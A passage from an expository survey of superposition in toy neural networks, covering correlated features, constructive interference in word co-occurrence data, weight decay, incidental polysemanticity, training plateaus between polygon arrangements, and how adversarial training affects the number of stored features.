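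A merged pair has a single direction, which stores the sum of the two features and discards the difference. Discarding the difference loses relatively little, because features that are always active together at q = 0.1 have a correlation of 0.73, so their sum varies more than six times as much as their difference. Merging six features into three pairs also leaves only three directions, which fit in a plane without positive overlap, whereas six do not. Elhage and colleagues conclude that superposition and principal component analysis are complementary strategies, with sparsity favouring superposition and correlation favouring principal component analysis.

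Merging two features lowers the loss, but nobody can then recover them separately from the merged direction, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the purpose. Shi and colleagues note that a method designed to find separate directions may treat merging as an error.

### When crosstalk is proportional to the signal

In these experiments, correlation mostly determined which features the model kept apart. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, study data in which many features share a few common causes. They argue that crosstalk in such data can be constructive, meaning it improves the reconstruction.

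Their argument starts with the linear model, where the best W^T W is a projection onto the m strongest principal components. If e_i is the error left in output i, the crosstalk on centred features is

c_i = (1 − ||W_i||²) z_i − e_i

This only rearranges the definition of the error, but it becomes informative when the covariance matrix has rank m or less, meaning that the data vary in at most m independent directions. The projection then loses nothing, so every e_i is zero and the crosstalk equals the missing fraction of the feature's own signal.

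The earlier example, in which exactly one of three features is active at a time, is a case of this kind. The model stores the features as a triangle with squared lengths of 2/3 and overlaps of −1/3. These overlaps do no harm because the three deviations always add up to zero, so minus one third of the sum of the other two equals plus one third of the feature's own deviation. In the loss, the feature benefit and interference parts are each v/9 per feature, and the cross term of −2v/9 cancels them.

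Prieto and colleagues call this linear superposition, meaning that the directions overlap but a linear readout can still recover the features. This uses "superposition" more broadly than usual. In the exact case, the data have no more independent directions of variation than the model has dimensions, so the model is doing ordinary linear compression. The concept adds to the theory of superposition by explaining overlaps whose removal would not lower the loss.

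Real data are at best approximately low-rank, so e_i is not zero. Prieto and colleagues expect that in this case the arrangement of directions makes much of the crosstalk useful, while a negative bias and the ReLU suppress false readings caused by the rest.

### Twelve features in a circle

Their first experiment used 12 on/off features arranged in a ring, like the months of the year. To produce each input, they picked a position on the ring, added noise to it, and made features near that position more likely to be active. They then trained linear and ReLU autoencoders with different numbers of dimensions.

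The linear models learned the strongest principal components at every width, so neighbouring features had similar directions. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU models learned the same circular pattern. With six to ten dimensions, they arranged features in antipodal pairs instead. At 12 dimensions, each feature had its own direction, and the weights no longer showed the circular pattern.

The switch at six dimensions is expected, since six are just enough to store 12 features in antipodal pairs. Pairing also adds little loss here, because features on opposite sides of the ring are rarely active together. With fewer dimensions, the model can't store all 12 features without positive overlaps, and its loss is lower when those overlaps are between neighbours.

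Even in this experiment, the data isn't purely low-rank, because each feature is switched on or off independently at random once the position on the ring is fixed. Two dimensions can capture the position but not these separate random choices.

### Words that occur together

To get more realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. Each feature represents one of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words, and equals 1 if that word appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. This gave about 1.6 million training inputs. The true features and their correlations are known, as in the toy model, but the correlations come from real text.

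In a ReLU autoencoder with 200 dimensions, the word directions formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and proper names. A cluster of scientific words contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay restored them. The researchers judged the clusters from two-dimensional maps of the directions, and three mapping methods gave similar results.

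In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order. The months occur together in text in a similar pattern, with January appearing more often with February and December than with August. No two month directions were orthogonal, yet a linear readout explained 98% of the variance of the month features. Seasonal words had directions similar to those of their months, so "December" added to the reading of "Christmas". When all 12 months appeared in a passage, their contributions to that reading nearly cancelled.

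The most direct evidence for constructive interference comes from comparing the model's output for a word in context with its output for that word alone. For "Christmas" alone, the output was 0.2 instead of 1. The other words brought the output closer to 1 in 81% of the validation passages that contained "Christmas", and in 81% of those that contained "Beatles". The model barely reconstructed "Beatles" alone, but explained more than half of its variance in real passages. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU kept the output for "Beatles" low.

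These examples show that crosstalk can help, but a linear readout was not enough for most words. At 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout explained at least half of the variance for each of 522 words, the most frequent ones. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear readout.

Different groups of words also lost their structure at different widths. As the number of dimensions grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still had an ordered arrangement. Words for which the model explained less than 30% of the variance still formed clusters by meaning, so the model can place a word near related words while storing little that is specific to it.

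### Why narrow models and weight decay favour shared directions

Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which equals the sum of the squared lengths of the feature directions. A code that stores all n features at full strength and relies on the ReLU to remove crosstalk needs a squared length of about 1 per feature, or about n in total. A projection onto m principal components has a total of exactly m. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the code and 200 for the projection.

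However, a model that gives m features their own dimensions and drops the rest also has a total of m, so the totals alone don't explain why models share directions. The explanation also requires the correlation between features. In the example with two features, a unit of squared length removes an error of v if it is given to one feature, and v(1 + r) if it is given to their shared direction. Correlation therefore lets the shared direction remove more error for the same squared length.

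One can see the effect of the penalty by considering a single principal component with variance V, stored with squared length p. If the penalty has strength λ, the total is

V(1 − p)² + λp

which is lowest at p = 1 − λ/(2V), or at 0 if V is below λ/2. Weight decay therefore shrinks every component a little and eliminates the weak ones. Kunin (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that linear autoencoders with such a penalty learn the principal components and shrink them. *Analysis of feature learning in weight-tied autoencoders via the mean field lens* (2021) reports the same selection in autoencoders with tied readouts. In one experiment, a group of 50 high-variance directions survived, while the weights for the other 450 shrank to zero.

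This also fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that, under strong weight decay, models represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. The features in that study were independent, so there were no strong shared components to keep.

A narrow hidden space has a similar effect without any penalty on the weights. When m is much smaller than n, storing all features at full length causes more crosstalk than the ReLU can remove without adding much loss, but the strongest principal components may capture much of the variation in only a few dimensions. In the experiments of Prieto and colleagues, this advantage grew with larger blocks of text. More words were active in each block, but it took fewer components to explain 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the ReLU model's output.

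### Circles with other causes

The circle of months is weaker evidence for constructive interference than the comparison of words with and without context, because a circle can arise in other ways. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the circle for word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words appear near each other. If the association between two months depends only on the time between them, the principal components of their embeddings are sine and cosine waves over the year. The two slowest waves are the strongest, and together they trace a circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries and obtains the circle of fifths for musical chords.

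Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their Wikipedia statistics, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still put the months in the right order around a circle. Words such as "ski" and "beach" carried the seasonal information. The correlations that produce a shape can therefore involve many features outside the group that forms it.

Networks can also learn circles from uncorrelated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair appearing only once. Its number embeddings formed a circle because the network used sines and cosines to add. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only the directions representing those sines and cosines, and fell to 3% when they removed those directions.

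### Reading the interference term

For a linear readout, one can still calculate the feature benefit and interference terms from W and the covariance matrix, but they no longer add up to the loss. A larger interference term also no longer implies a worse code. In the two-feature example at r = 1, the shared direction has an interference term of 0.5 and no loss, whereas [1, 0] has no interference and a loss of 1.

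To find out whether crosstalk harms a particular feature, one has to include the cross term. In the linear model, crosstalk lowers the error on feature i if

Var(c_i) < 2(1 − ||W_i||²) Cov(z_i, c_i)

Crosstalk can help only when the model returns a feature at less than full strength. At full strength, the right-hand side of this condition is zero, so the condition can never be met.

No such formula exists with a ReLU, but one can compare the output with and without the other active features, as Prieto and colleagues did for "Beatles". They do not have a complete mathematical account of when constructive interference or filtering dominates. Guo and colleagues' theory of large models doesn't give one either, because it treats the crosstalk on a feature as random noise unrelated to the feature's own value.

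## Why might training end with a different arrangement?

The feature benefit and interference terms give the loss of any arrangement, but training may not reach the one with the lowest loss. Gradient descent starts from random weights and makes small changes that lower the loss, without comparing whole arrangements. It can therefore stop at one arrangement even when another has a lower loss, or at any of several with equal loss. The starting weights, extra penalties in the loss and the choice of training inputs all affect which arrangement it reaches.

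### The pull on one feature direction

In the linear model, gradient descent lengthens each feature direction towards length 1 and reduces its overlaps with the others, whether positive or negative. With a ReLU readout and zero biases, negative overlaps add nothing to L_1. Differentiating L_1 at equal importance, and leaving out constant factors, shows that gradient descent then changes W_i in proportion to

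(1 − ||W_i||²) W_i − Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j) W_j

The first part comes from feature benefit and the second from interference, which now stops pushing two directions apart once they are at 90 degrees. If the angle grows wider than that, nothing narrows it again.

Two features in two dimensions could each have a dedicated dimension, but half of all runs end with overlapping directions. If the random starting directions are more than 90 degrees apart, which happens half the time, the interference part is zero, so both directions grow to length 1 and keep their angle. If they start closer together, they move apart until they are at right angles. Both outcomes have an L_1 of zero. Inputs with both features active push the directions towards right angles, but this effect is weak for rare independent features because it is proportional to q².

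Training can also leave a feature almost unrepresented for a long time. Suppose four features in a plane form two antipodal pairs, and a fifth has a very short vector midway between two of the others. Feature benefit lengthens the fifth vector, but crosstalk with its two neighbours almost exactly cancels this. The vector can grow only because the others move aside slightly, and it grows at a rate proportional to the cube of its length. Starting from a length of 0.01, it takes roughly a thousand times as long to reach an appreciable length as it would without the other features.

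### Sharing a neuron with room to spare

Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that features can end up sharing a neuron even if there are enough neurons for all of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity. An earlier report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes the model as a tied autoencoder with a ReLU output, no biases, and at least as many hidden neurons as features. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with the value 1.

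The loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. Since only one feature is active at a time, the hidden vector is W_i, and the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Without the penalty, rotating all the feature directions together would leave the loss unchanged, so individual neurons would have no special meaning. For a W_i of a given length, the penalty is smaller when the feature uses few neurons.

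There are now three forces on a feature direction: feature benefit, interference and regularization, which is the effect of the penalty. Feature benefit increases each weight in proportion to its size, while regularization reduces every non-zero weight by the same amount. Weights above the threshold

λ / (1 − ||W_i||²)

therefore grow, and smaller ones shrink. For example, suppose a feature has weights of 0.8 and 0.5 on two neurons, and λ is 0.075, with constant factors again left out. The squared length is 0.89, so feature benefit adds 0.088 to the first weight and 0.055 to the second per unit of time. The penalty subtracts 0.075 from both. The larger weight grows and the smaller one shrinks, until the feature uses a single neuron. This is usually the neuron on which it happened to have the largest starting weight.

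With m neurons, two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. What happens next depends on the signs of the two weights.

- If the signs are the same, the dot product is positive and interference pushes both weights down. One or both quickly fall to zero.
- If the signs are opposite, the dot product is negative. The ReLU removes the crosstalk, so nothing separates the features and they become an antipodal pair on that neuron.

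There are about n²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions are of the second kind, so the expected number of shared neurons is about n²/(4m). With 256 features, that is 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. In training runs over this range of widths, the number of shared neurons followed the n²/m trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate. Widening the layer therefore eliminates sharing only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features.

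A commenter on the report predicted that there would be much less sharing if features sometimes occurred together, because an antipodal pair then causes errors. The reply was that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but nobody had tested how the amount of sharing depends on this. A pair that has already formed would be hard to break up. Turning one of its directions by a small angle towards an unused neuron reduces the error in proportion to the square of the angle but raises the L1 penalty in proportion to the angle, so a small enough turn always increases the total loss.

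Noise in the neurons can also cause incidental sharing, according to Lecomte and colleagues. But in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that another kind of noise, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of features that networks effectively represented. Both findings can be true. If a network stores each feature in several neurons as a backup, each neuron may respond to more features while the network as a whole has room for fewer.

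Shi and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell from a neuron's mixed responses why the mixing arose. An incidental pair of features looks the same in W^T W as a pair that formed because dimensions were scarce. To tell them apart, one would have to count the recoverable features and compare the total with the number of dimensions.

Incidental sharing depends on the path of training, so changing the path may prevent it. *Incidental polysemanticity* proposes copying a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to each copy's incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy will keep one feature. This remains a proposal. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports an experiment with a related aim, in which networks started with negative biases and were trained without a penalty. They reached a lower loss than the best network trained with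 an L1 penalty, and their neurons were about as specialised. The starting biases changed which solution training found without altering the loss of each solution, as a penalty would.

### Pauses between polygons

In the model of Lecomte and colleagues, some arrangements have the same loss, and the starting weights determine which of them training reaches. Starting weights can also lead training to an arrangement with a higher loss than necessary, as Chen and colleagues showed in 2023 for features stored in a plane. Their data has one active feature per input, so the average loss is L_1 divided by n.

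They looked for critical points, which are weights and biases at which the gradient is zero. Regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points if the feature vectors' lengths and the biases have the right values and the model drops all other features. A dropped feature whose bias is zero or negative adds 1/(3n) to the average loss, or 1/18 with six features. If the bias instead equals the feature's mean, 1/(2n), this loss is 12.5% lower with six features.

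Near a critical point the gradient is small, so training slows and the loss plateaus. Chen and colleagues trained models with six features and two dimensions, starting close to two antipodal pairs. The plateaus occurred at the losses of the critical points they had found. In several runs, the loss stayed near 0.104, the value for two antipodal pairs when the model outputs the mean for one of the two dropped features. It then fell quickly to 0.069 as the directions shifted into a pentagon. Other runs stayed at higher losses because some stored features had such negative biases that their outputs were always zero. Of 30 runs with different random seeds, only seven moved from one critical point to another.

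None of the runs went on to the hexagon, although its loss is only 0.048. Chen and colleagues suggest that this step may be possible but very unlikely. The reason is that only a large change would reach the hexagon. In the pentagon, the stored features have biases of −0.28. If the sixth feature has an equally negative bias and a direction shorter than about 0.24, it produces no output, and the other features' biases block its crosstalk. Small changes to its direction then have no effect on the loss, so the gradient for that direction is zero. If its bias is instead set to output the feature's mean, a short direction adds crosstalk to that output, which raises the loss about twice as fast as the feature's own signal lowers it.

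Chen and colleagues also sampled weights from a Bayesian posterior, which assigns probabilities to weights according to a prior and how well they fit the data. Unlike gradient descent, this method does not have to follow a path of decreasing loss. Their theory predicted that the most common arrangement would change from the pentagon to the hexagon at about 600 examples, and in the samples it changed between 600 and 700.

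The theory balances loss against complexity, measured by the local learning coefficient. For the pentagon and hexagon, the coefficient is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights and biases alters the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, so the hexagon becomes more probable only once there is enough data for its lower loss to outweigh its greater complexity. The loss also fell as the estimated complexity rose in the training runs. Chen and colleagues proposed that every jump during training corresponds to a jump in the posterior, but the evidence was inconclusive for two of the jumps they observed.

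Later work has mostly studied larger models, where individual polygons matter less. Guo and colleagues found that the random starting point also matters less in these models. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 theory in which superposition makes the loss fall as a power of training time. They also caution that the phase diagrams of Elhage and colleagues show the arrangements that training reached, which may not be the best possible ones.

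Bereska and colleagues tracked the number of effective features during grokking, when a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after it has learned its training data. The number fell sharply at that point. This resembles the sudden changes between polygons, although the network was learning an algorithm and the number of features fell.

### Training against worst-case crosstalk

Changing the training inputs can change the best arrangement as well as the path to it. In adversarial training, some inputs contain a small disturbance chosen to cause as much error as possible. Suppose the disturbance changes the input by a vector δ of length ε. As long as the reading of feature i stays positive, it changes by

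Σ_j (W_i·W_j) δ_j

The largest possible change is ε ||W_i||² / √C_i, where C_i is the feature's capacity. For a feature at full strength, this is ε with a dedicated dimension, 1.41ε with half a dimension and 2.24ε with a fifth of one. With 100 features, the square of this largest change is 100 times the average squared change from random disturbances of the same length.

Under ordinary training, an antipodal pair adds little to the loss because its features seldom occur together. But a disturbance can slightly raise many overlapping features on the same input, even if they rarely occur together in the data. Interference then adds more to the loss, while the benefit of storing a rare feature stays small.

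In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in ReLU models with 100 equally important features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 models with activation probabilities from 0.1 to 1. They then trained a second set, giving disturbed inputs half the weight in the loss. The disturbances were about 10% as long as a typical input.

Gorton and Lewis found that, at a given sparsity, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the average off-diagonal entry of W^T W was about twice as large after ordinary training as after adversarial training. Among the ordinary models, those with more superposition were generally easier to disturb, though vulnerability dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs. Many of the adversarially trained models were also more robust than their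 amount of superposition would suggest. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that robustness depends on the pattern of overlaps between features as well as the total overlap.

Their explanation is that ordinary training minimizes average interference, whereas adversarial training minimizes worst-case interference. They offer this as an intuition, without deriving it. It fits the calculation above, in which features with less capacity are easier to disturb.

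*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* gives a different explanation: adversarial training discards features that are easy to disturb, which leaves fewer to store. In its first experiment, which used the same model size at four sparsities between 0.78 and 0.90, the adversarially trained models dropped more features at every sparsity. The features they kept had total overlaps closer to −1, as in antipodal pairs, than the dropped features did. This comparison is weak evidence because the dropped features had directions shorter than 0.01, so their actual crosstalk was negligible, but the analysis scaled them up to length 1 before measuring their overlaps.

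All 100 features in that experiment had the same distribution, so none was inherently easier to disturb than another. A second experiment multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsities. The ordinary model dropped none at the two highest sparsities, so adversarial training there reduced the number of stored features from 100 to 30, or from 5 to 1.5 per dimension.

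This result is unsurprising given the sizes of the features. At a sparsity of 0.9, an active weak feature has a value of about 0.19, while the disturbance has a length of about 0.9. The disturbance can therefore erase a weak feature or create a false one several times a weak feature's usual size. Dropping the weak features also adds little to the loss, because squared error weights a strong feature 900 times as heavily as an equally common weak one. The two explanations are compatible, since worst-case crosstalk can explain why a model stores fewer features even when they are identical, and differences in strength can determine which features it drops.

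The evidence from image networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a network's activations from a few learned directions at a time. The activations of more robust versions were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. They could not measure superposition in these networks directly.

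Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training can instead increase the number of effective features while making a network more robust. They estimated this number from the share p_i of total activation that each sparse-autoencoder feature receives:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Bereska and colleagues divided F by the number of neurons to measure superposition. In several kinds of image network, including ResNet-18, adversarial training raised F when the task was simple and the network had capacity to spare, and lowered it when the task was complex or capacity was limited. They conclude that their results contradict the idea that superposition causes vulnerability.

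However, F also depends on how evenly the activation is spread across features. Whatever the angles between their directions, four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an F of about 2.6, and four with equal shares give 4. A rise in F therefore need not mean more crosstalk. These results are also consistent with the toy-model experiments. With 100 features for 20 dimensions, those models have little spare capacity, and in that situation Bereska and colleagues also found that adversarial training reduces the number of features.
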